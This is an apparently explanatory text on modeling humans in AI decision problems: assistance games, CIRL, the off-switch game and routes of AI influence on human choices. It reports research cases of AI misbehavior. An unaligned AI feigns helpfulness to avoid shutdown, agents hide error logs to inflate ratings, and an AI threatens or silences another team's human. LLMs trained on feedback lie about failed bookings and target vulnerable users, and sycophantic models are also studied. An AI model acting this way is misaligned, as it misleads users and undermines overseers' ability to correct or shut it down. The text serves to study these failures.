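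Even with a shared payoff, the manager and the AI may fail to coordinate. The AI gains nothing by being honest if the manager rejects everything without reading the reports, and the manager is right to ignore the reports if they are uninformative, so these two policies also form a Nash equilibrium, with a value of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding the best pair of policies is not the same as solving the game, because a real human and AI have to coordinate without knowing each other's strategy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues measure how much a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly lose compared with the best pair of policies.

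### The price of a square

To predict what the human will do at a decision node, the modeler has to specify what the human is trying to maximize and how they choose a decision rule. Even then, the diagram may allow more than one prediction. The 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues describes a worker who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and the firm's hiring system is given only their education. With the same diagram and payoffs, the worker's expected utility can be 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. It is 5 if nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone, and 3.5 if everyone goes because the firm is less likely to hire people who didn't.

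Modeling a human's choice as a decision node can produce a game with many equilibria. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives a deterrence example in which an adversary's choice of whether to attack is another agent's decision node, and the resulting game has eight Nash equilibria. Modeling that choice as a chance node would give a single prediction for each policy of the deterring side, though the prediction might be wrong.

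A square can also represent a human who is not perfectly rational. The modeler assumes that the human accepts any policy whose expected utility is within some amount ε of the best available. If ε is 0.1, a committed AI can call 87.5% of bad projects good, which gives an approval rate of 0.95 and a value of −0.1 for the manager. If ε is 0.2, the AI can call every project good, as it can when the manager is modeled as a trusting circle. Raising ε from 0 to 0.2 therefore moves the result from that of the rational manager to that of the trusting one.

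Some researchers start with two decision-makers and then fix the human's decision rule to make the problem easier to solve. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to help people build houses in Minecraft. They describe the human as another agent, not an outside source of feedback, but they train the assistant with a fixed model of human behavior, which leaves only one decision-maker. With the assistant's help, the simulated human completed about 80% of the house instead of 71%, and needed 158 building actions instead of 200. Real participants also took fewer actions with the assistant. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski model a human and an AI as players who respond to each other, and show that the AI's problem again reduces to one with a single decision-maker.

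The Minecraft results suggest that a fixed rule can be good enough when the AI shares the human's goal. They are weaker evidence about an AI that gains from misleading people, because people who notice will stop trusting it. If the AI called every project good and the manager approved them all, the chance of the first ten all turning out well would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so a manager who sees the outcomes would soon have a reason to change the rule.

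### Choosing the node type

- Use a circle if the human's behavior is known and unlikely to change with the AI's policy, or if the analysis has to allow for any human policy.
- Use a square if the human may teach the AI, or may find out about its policy and adapt. Give the human a utility node, and state how closely they are assumed to maximize it.
- With a square, state whether the human knows the AI's policy before choosing their own, and which equilibrium the prediction relies on.
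- If the right shape is unclear, work through both. If the AI's best policy differs, find out how people respond before relying on either answer.
- Whatever the shape, check which arrows lead into the human's node and what the AI's utility depends on.

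## Giving the human an action channel in an assistance game

Once the modeler has drawn the human's choice as a square, the human needs a way to act. An assistance game provides an action channel, which consists of a set of actions reserved for the human and the route by which those actions affect the AI and the world.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their version of the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine watches a person act and infers what reward function they are maximizing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with building a helper this way. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as if nobody were watching, but someone who makes coffee efficiently never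 shows the robot where the spare coffee is. In CIRL, the robot's goal is always to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and the human may act inefficiently to teach the robot.

### The rules of the game

The game has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, S;
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and a separate one for the robot, A^R;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state and depends on both players' actions;
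- a reward parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players share;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance first picks the starting state and θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both players see the current state, each chooses an action, and each then sees what the other did. The best pair of policies maximizes

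E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ].

In a causal influence diagram of an assistance game, θ is a chance node, drawn as a circle, with arrows to every reward and information links to the human's decision nodes, drawn as squares. Arrows run from both players' decision nodes to the next state. Dotted information links run from the human's past actions to the robot's later decisions, but no link runs from θ to the robot's decisions.

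Two features of this diagram protect the human. First, no arrow enters θ, which represents what the human wants, so no directed path from the robot's action can pass through θ, and the robot has no instrumental control incentive on it. Second, θ affects what the human does, so the human's action is evidence about θ. The robot can use that evidence to learn about θ without changing it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* notes that the robot may not know its total reward even when the game ends, because it never sees its rewards.

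The shared reward matters too. Laidlaw and colleagues tried training a Minecraft assistant with rewards only for the blocks it placed or broke itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

### Paperclips and staples

The paperclip game is small enough to solve by hand. As before, the human makes two items and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

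If the human acts as if alone, they make two of whichever item they prefer, and the robot makes 90 more of the same. The pair gets 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. That larger number averages 0.75, so the expected value is 92 × 0.75 = 69. This human makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

Now suppose that the human can use "one of each" to ask for 50 of each. The total is then 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, so the human should switch from one message to the other where

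92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

On the staples side, 92(1 − θ) = 51 gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446. Between these thresholds the human makes one of each.

The gain from doing so is largest at θ = 0.5, where the pair gets 51 instead of 46, and falls steadily to zero at either threshold, so it averages 2.5 over this range. The preference lies in this range with probability 10/92, so the expected value rises by 25/92, or about 0.27, to 69.27.

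The robot has no reason to deviate either. After seeing two paperclips, it knows θ lies between 51/92 and 1, with an average of about 0.78, so 90 paperclips are worth about 70, compared with 50 for 50 of each item. After seeing one of each, its estimate of θ is 0.5, so 90 of either item would be worth only 45, while 50 of each are still worth 50.

Some other cases show how much the channel is worth:

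| What the robot can see | Expected value for the pair |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5 |
| The action of a human who ignores the robot | 69 |
| The action of a human who teaches | 69.27 |
| θ itself | 69.28 |

With three possible messages, the human and robot get almost all the value they would get if the robot knew θ. Most of this value comes from the robot watching the human at all. Teaching adds little because it changes the human's action for only about 11% of preferences.

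Teaching can matter more in larger problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human steering a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A human who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching human visited other good areas as well. The robot learned more from the teaching human by all three measures over 500 randomly chosen reward functions.

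The players also have to agree on what the messages mean. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a human with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing red to get the blue object works if both players expect it. In the paperclip game, the human could make two staples to ask for 90 paperclips. With the thresholds adjusted, this reversed code is also a Nash equilibrium, with an expected value of 68.28. But if the human uses the natural code and the robot assumes the reversed one, the expected value is only about 24.8, less than half of what the robot would achieve without watching the human. Fisac's group suggests that robots should take into account people's tendency to settle on whichever code stands out.

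### Turning two players into one planner

Finding the best pair of policies is easier in an assistance game than in a general team problem because the only private information is θ. In a general team problem, each player has private information and must reason about what the other knows, and the standard algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single coordinator can plan for both players. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make two paperclips if θ is above 0.554, two staples if it is below 0.446, and one of each otherwise". The human applies the rule to θ and takes the resulting action. Because the coordinator wrote the rule and sees the action, it can work out what the action implies about θ.

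The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible preferences. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same expected reward.

The reduction also shows why the robot's belief about θ is all it needs to remember. Suppose two histories lead to the same world state and leave the robot with the same probabilities for θ. Future rewards depend only on the state, θ and what the players do next, so the rest of the history can't help the robot choose. Some optimal pair of policies therefore has the robot use only the current state and its belief, while the human uses both of these and θ. To follow such a policy, a real person would have to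 keep track of the robot's belief.

The coordinator still has a huge number of options at each step. If θ can take ten values and the human and robot each have three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules for the human and 177,147 combinations of a rule with a robot action.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts this to three. Its method plans backwards from the end of the game, and each robot plan it evaluates already specifies how the robot will respond to each human action. The human knows θ and the state, so the method can calculate the human's best action for each θ directly instead of trying every rule. It still finds an optimal policy, and it reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences.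 In tests, it made exact planning faster by several orders of magnitude.

The same change allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational. The planner only needs to know how the probability of each action depends on its value Q, the reward that the team can expect after it. A common choice is the Boltzmann rule,

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action)),

under which better actions are more likely. With β near 0 the human chooses almost at random, and with a very large β they almost always choose the best action.

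### A robot that expects to be taught

Fisac and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule to model teaching in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn the human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that uses ordinary IRL fails to work out the recipe from this. A robot that expects to be taught sees the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

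With four possible recipes, the team's chance of cooking the right one was:

| Human | Ordinary IRL | Human teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very noisy) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Fully rational | 71% | 100% |

These figures come from simulated humans who follow the model the robot assumes, so they show how much teaching could help but not how well real cooks would do.

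Misreading the human can also make a robot impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* demonstrates this with a building task. Two blocks are already in place. The human adds a third, and then the robot adds a fourth. The human wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who ignored the robot would always place their block at the side if they wanted A, and would choose the side or the top with equal probability if they wanted B.

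Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 25%, and the human places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human is ignoring it calculates

P(A | side) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot is certain that they want B and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, a human who wants A cannot get it.

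The remedy is for the robot to expect the human to teach it. A human who wants B can place the first block on top without losing reward, so the players can reserve the side for A. The robot then reads a block at the side as a request for A, and the human can get either shape regardless of the robot's initial beliefs. The paper proves that in games where every goal has its own signal, which the human can send without losing reward, one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. Computing this pair takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

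This only works if the human follows the convention. If the human ignores the robot, the robot that expects teaching builds A whenever the human wants A, but builds B only half the time when the human wants B, so it succeeds 62.5% of the time overall. The other robot always builds B and succeeds 75% of the time. Expecting teaching can therefore lower the average result with an untrained user, even though it gives more control to a user who learns the convention. The paper puts more weight on control and argues that the robot becomes more responsive even if its model of the human is inaccurate.

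### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The methods so far compute both players' policies in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead study a human and an assistant who learn while playing the same game T times. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change between rounds, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins.

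Their measure of failure compares the players with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (best pair's total reward) − (players' total reward).

The paper gives learning algorithms for both players that run in a reasonable time and keep this regret to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.632, so if the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guaranteed reward per round approaches about 0.57.

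The rate improves to √T if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human send the assistant a new policy as a sequence of actions. Halving the regret per round then takes only four times as many rounds. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor larger than 0.632 unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The algorithms treat the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the assistant's response to it. The human chooses the pair that is best for their current preference. Adding a pair helps less when the set already has many good ones, and there are efficient methods for choosing sets when this is the case. The human's algorithm computes good sets and rarely changes its choice, so that the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action.

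The guarantee holds only if both players follow suitable algorithms, which is a demanding requirement for a person. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, unlike the robot in the standard diagram. If a real assistant saw only the user's ratings, the guarantee would apply to those ratings and not to what the user wants.

### Assistance at scale

The Minecraft assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer. The goal is a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, counting air. Only the human can see a blueprint. The team earns 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 point for each incorrect one.

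An assistant trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training it didn't know what the human was building and most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points. Even with adjustments to its training, it built only about 7% of the house. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the goal and the human's next action, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to plan. This assistant built about 27% of the house.

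To choose a model of the human, the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several models with them. After five minutes of building alone, people had finished 42% of a house on average. Models that maximized reward finished about 96%, and models that only imitated people finished between 13% and 18%. The closest model combined imitation with planning and finished 44%.

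In a test, real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating one. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

Laidlaw's group outlines how to train language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a task description that only the human player sees. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the task was done. The assistant would get no reward for fooling the human player unless it also fooled the judge, and asking a clarifying question could increase its reward later in the conversation.

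Some designers keep the human's action channel open without having the AI infer θ. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. The training needed only existing text and no human feedback. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

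### The off-switch game

The human's most important action may be to stop the AI. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is considering an act but does not know the act's value to the human, U. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

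Suppose U is equally likely to be 10 or −5, and that the human knows which it is and stops only bad acts.

| Robot's choice | If U = 10 | If U = −5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's only objective is to maximize the human's utility. It has no separate rule about obedience, but it still waits, because if the human stops it, the act must have been bad, and not acting serves that objective better.

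To state this in general, let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an act of value U go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, which here is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's utilities from a message about their preferences. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to each act.

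The result depends on the arrow from U to the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell's group considers replacing the human's square with a circle that lets the act go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever U is. The switch then gives the robot no information about whether the act is good, and waiting is worth p × 2.5, which is never more than acting at once. But a circle that kept the arrow and followed the rule "stop the act if U is negative" would make waiting worth 5 again. So the robot's incentive to wait comes from the information about U in the human's choice, and a square without that information would not provide it.

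The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the act is good with probability q, acting at once is worth 15q − 5 and waiting is worth 10q. When acting is better than switching off, the robot therefore gains 5(1 − q) by waiting, which is only 0.5 at q = 0.9. If asking the human caused a delay that reduced the payoff by 1, the robot would ask only when q was below 0.8. A robot that has learned θ well may therefore stop asking, unless the human knows something else it doesn't, such as a fact about the situation that would make the act disastrous.

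### What the design assumes

All these results assume that only the human can act through the human's channel. In the game, the action sets are separate, so neither the robot nor anyone else can take the human's actions. A real robot receives keystrokes, speech or video, and has to assume that they came from the right person. If a stranger made two staples in the paperclip game, the robot would make 90 more for someone who might want paperclips. Separate action sets also don't stop the robot from affecting what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an optimal assistant must sometimes do this.

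The design also assumes that the robot cannot change θ. The missing arrow represents this assumption but doesn't make it true. If the reward depended on the human's final preference, the robot would have the same reason to persuade the human as the AI serving the tea drinker. With a human who cared only about paperclips, the pair would always get 92 instead of an average of 69.27. Ananthakrishnan's group lets preferences change, but only on a schedule fixed before play. The group proves that if preferences can instead depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits to what the players can learn.

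Finally, the robot has to know the human's decision rule, because it uses the rule to infer θ from each action. The 24.8 in the paperclip game and the wrong shapes in the building task both come from using the wrong rule. In the off-switch game, a robot that expects the human to make enough mistakes may do better by ignoring the switch. A human who is teaching the robot likewise has to know what it believed at the start and how it will interpret each action, or they can't tell which action will teach it the right thing.

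## Tracing how an AI can influence the human's choice

The rules of an assistance game prevent the robot from changing the human's actions or preferences, but a real system may not have such rules. Even if an AI cannot make a person's choice for them, it may be able to change what they choose, as the project-reporting AI did by misleading its manager.

To audit a diagram, the modeler starts at each of the AI's decision nodes and checks four routes to the human's choice:

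| Route | Arrows | Example | Sign that the model left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human observes | AI's action → what the human sees → human's choice | An assistant deletes an error message from a log | The human's information links come straight from the state of the world |
| What each option will cost the human | Human's choice → AI's later action → human's utility | An AI will stop working for a week if the manager rejects its project | The human has no utility node, or the AI's later actions don't lead to it |
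| The human's decision rule | AI's action → human's tastes, beliefs or habits → human's choice | An AI talks a tea drinker into wanting water | The human's preferences or rule stay the same at every step, and nothing points to them |
| The channel that carries the choice | Human's choice → signal → its effect, with another arrow from the AI's action to the signal | A robot switches off its microphone before anyone can say "stop" | An arrow runs straight from the human's choice to its effect |

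If a route is missing from the diagram, the modeler should be able to name a fact about the system that closes it.

The usual path test applies once the arrows are in place, but it can miss threats and bribes because the AI carries them out after the human has chosen. To show threats and bribes, the modeler needs the extra decision-rule nodes that Hammond and colleagues introduced.

It is also easy to miss the AI's influence on the human's decision rule when the human's choice is a square, because the diagram then lets the human pick any rule. To show this influence, the modeler can add a node for the person's current tastes or beliefs, with an arrow from the AI's action to that node and another from that node to the choice. Influencing the rule differs from changing what the person observes. One false weather forecast changes what someone sees today, but years of them may change the person's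 rule by teaching them to ignore every forecast.

In the channel route, the human chooses freely, but the AI alters or blocks the signal that carries the choice. This signal may be a keystroke, a recorded rating or the data that updates the AI's reward function.

### A threat against someone else's user

The audit should cover every human in the diagram, including people the AI doesn't work for. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) shows why with a game about vaccines. Two teams play, each made up of a human and an AI with the same reward. The payoffs are like those of the paperclip game, with a type-one vaccine worth θ and a type-two vaccine worth 1 − θ. Each team has its own θ, which only its human knows at the start. Each human says which type they prefer, and each AI then makes 90 of one type or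 50 of each. The first team's AI can also commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines.

Suppose θ is 0.8 for the first team's human and 0.2 for the second's, and each team's reward counts the vaccines made by both teams. If the second human gives no useful answer, the second AI does best by making 50 of each type.

| What happens | First team's reward | Second team's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans answer honestly and there is no threat | 90 | 90 |
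| The second human gives in to the threat | 122 | 68 |
| The second human answers honestly and the first AI destroys everything | 0 | 0 |

The second human does best to give in, since 68 is better than nothing. Carrying out the threat would also leave the first team with nothing, so the threat works only if the AI can commit to it.

The first AI gains because the second AI fails to learn what its own human wants. The first AI's threat affects the second human's answer, which affects the second AI's choice of vaccines and, through it, the first team's reward. A diagram of the first team alone would not include this path.

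In Ward's (2022) longer, informal account with the same title, the first AI poisons the second human, who then gives no feedback. The motive is the same as for a threat, but poison disables the person instead of changing the consequences of an honest answer. If designers only made threats impossible, the AI would still have the same reason to silence the human by other means.

Manipulation also makes the human's choice unreliable evidence of their preferences. Ward considers a manipulator that can make a person behave in any way and picks the behavior regardless of who the person is. Observers then cannot learn anything about the person's preferences from what they do. An observer who cannot tell whether the person is being manipulated faces the same problem, even if the manipulator never acts.

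### When observing is worth more than manipulating

Ward and colleagues base their remedy on the principle that an AI agent will try to manipulate a person's choice if changing it is more valuable to the agent than observing what it would have been. One way to protect a choice is therefore to make it more informative to the agent.

Their "shared value prior" does this by having the AI assume that all humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, it assumes that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. This number comes from the payoffs. Ninety vaccines of type one are worth 90θ, and 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so making 90 is better only if

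90θ > 50, or θ > 5/9 = 1/2 + 1/18.

Suppose the first human prefers type one. If the second human prefers type two, their values of θ lie on opposite sides of one half and less than 1/18 apart, so both must be between 4/9 and 5/9. The first AI learns from this disagreement that it should make 50 of each type. If the second human also prefers type one, an honest answer leads the second AI to make 90 more of the vaccines the first human wants. Either way, the first AI has a reason to let the second human answer freely.

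Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Ward's account that this is a temporary solution at best. As the AI learns its own human's preferences, it has less to learn from the other human and may eventually start manipulating them. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward agreed and was unsure about endorsing the prior, but thought it was the right type of solution. The AI might stay uncertain for longer if its human were also uncertain, or if the model let preferences change over time.

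With the earlier θ values of 0.8 and 0.2, a false assumption would lead the first AI to take the humans' disagreement as proof that both values were close to one half. It would make 50 vaccines of each type, worth 50 to its human, instead of 90 of type one, worth 72.

Ward and colleagues list other weaknesses of the principle. Influencing a choice may be worth more than observing it even when people's values are similar. The AI can also learn something from making a threat, by seeing whether the target gives in. It might also treat the other human as an "information pump" and interrogate them for everything they know, which shows that the principle protects a person's choice but not necessarily the person.

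### Influence through what the human doesn't know

A modeler may want to know whether an AI influences a human's choice by exploiting the human's ignorance. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) tests this by adding an information link from some variable V to the human's decision, so that the human can see V before choosing. If the AI's incentive to influence the choice then disappears, the influence depended on what the human believed about V. If the human would also have chosen differently after seeing V, the AI has an incentive to deceive them about it.

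In one example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. A human sees whether it helps people and then decides whether to shut it down. The human gets a utility of 1 for leaving an aligned AI on or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it doesn't. An aligned AI also gets 1 more for helping and 1 less for not helping, and these amounts are reversed for an unaligned AI.

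If the AI helped only when it was aligned, the human would shut down the unaligned kind. But an unaligned AI can get 9 by helping and staying on, compared with −9 by revealing its type. In one Nash equilibrium, both kinds help and the human leaves both on, getting an average of 0. With a link from the AI's type to the human's decision, the human would always choose correctly and get 1. The AI's behavior affects the choice only when this link is missing, so the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type.

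The test also helps to distinguish the routes of influence. If the AI still influences the choice after the human can see V, it must be using another route, such as a threat or another unseen variable. To apply the test, the modeler needs the payoffs as well as the arrows, because the test requires finding the equilibria.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a case in which the AI acts on a computer while the people comparing its work see only a log. In their example, the AI can install software with a command that hides error messages. A person who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the installation failed or the AI never tried.

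With invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 3, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2, because nobody knows to repair it. Half of all attempts succeed. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure and an 80% chance that the AI skipped the task, which is worth 0. The person therefore values an empty log at −0.4.

| Policy | Real average value | Average value as it looks to the person |
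|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on this person's comparisons favors hiding errors. Showing errors would look better to the person only if they thought that a failure had been hidden more than half the time when the log was empty.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such training. They assume that the events completely determine what the human sees, and that the human compares outputs by their expected value given the human's own beliefs, with some random error. They also assume unlimited comparisons and a learning method that treats the human as having seen everything. Suppose that the policy that looks best is not really the best, and the best policy is not among those that look best. Then the policy that looks best must show at least one of two failures, compared with the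 truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the human overestimates the AI's performance more than before, and the policy looks better as a result.
- Overjustification means that the human underestimates the AI's performance less than before, but the real value is lower.

The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

apparent value − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

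The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the left side must be larger for the trained policy. This means that either its overestimate is higher or its underestimate is lower.

Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation. As an example of overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe an installation that normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If the person tends to suspect that no output means the AI skipped the task, the AI learns to print a long log. The log is truthful, but the person would rather not read it, and the information isn't worth the trouble.

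Designers could instead give the learning method the person's beliefs after each log. In four small simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the person's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback left more than one possible answer. The same ambiguity caused the remaining failure. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was ready to hide errors, so the comparisons can't show how the person values the two cases separately.

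### When hiding information helps the human

An assistant that shares the human's payoff gains nothing from merely making a good impression. Emmons and colleagues give an example similar to the one with the hidden errors. An assistant can turn on error logging before it tries to install some software, which works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, they run it only when the software works and get 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on.

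This example also contains the observation route, but the AI's utility depends on the result, not on how the log looks. Even an assistant with the right utility sometimes hides information. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human strictly more information. They find three reasons why an assistant might interfere for the human's benefit.

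An assistant may influence a human's choice because it has information it cannot state directly. For example, a human asks for a list of available versions of a program and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but can communicate this only by removing items from the list. If one of four versions is compatible, a human choosing at random from the full list has a 25% chance of picking it. Removing the other three raises the chance to 100%.

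Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies avoids such actions if the assistant has no private information or can send the human unlimited messages. They doubt that messages always solve the problem in practice, because reading takes time and people may misunderstand. The filtered list is less of an exception than it seems, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can tell that the missing items are incompatible, and so learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the definition of interference accounts for the assistant's whole policy in this way, some optimal pair always avoids interference.

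Human error provides another reason. Someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they make more mistakes when the difference looks small. With the manual they get

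½ × 1 × 0.731 + ½ × 7 × 0.999 ≈ 3.86,

and with the summary 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93. The summary is slightly better, even though the assistant knows nothing that the human couldn't have read.

The third reason is to learn what the human wants, which the assistant does here by showing them something false. For example, a human might care a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If neither machine on offer has a graphics processor, they choose the brand they like. The assistant could make one machine appear to have a graphics processor, learn the more important preference from the human's choice, and use it in later decisions. It doesn't need to deceive the human if they can tell it their preferences, or if both players follow a suitable code.

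Hiding information has a drawback, because the human may know things that the assistant doesn't. Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one quality that the human could see and another that only the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average result. With more private information, the assistant did best by hiding more products. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounts to making the choice for them.

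### Language models and the people who rate them

These results describe optimal policies. To see what training produces, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, and the team found similar behavior in larger models.

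In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When the researchers used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead influenced the rating more subtly, by steering users away from booking.

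In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them gave high ratings to a model that encouraged the harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged the behavior in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

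An audit should therefore also look at the information links into the AI's decision. A link from a user's traits to the AI's answer lets the AI choose whom to influence and how. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

Studies with simulated users show what training can do, but not how real people respond. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others to one that did not. Afterwards they answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

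| Measure | Effect of the flattering model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rating of the AI's answers | About 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about invented conflicts, and the effects on belief and willingness to repair were larger, at 62% and 28%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Science* on three experiments with 2,405 people. They found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

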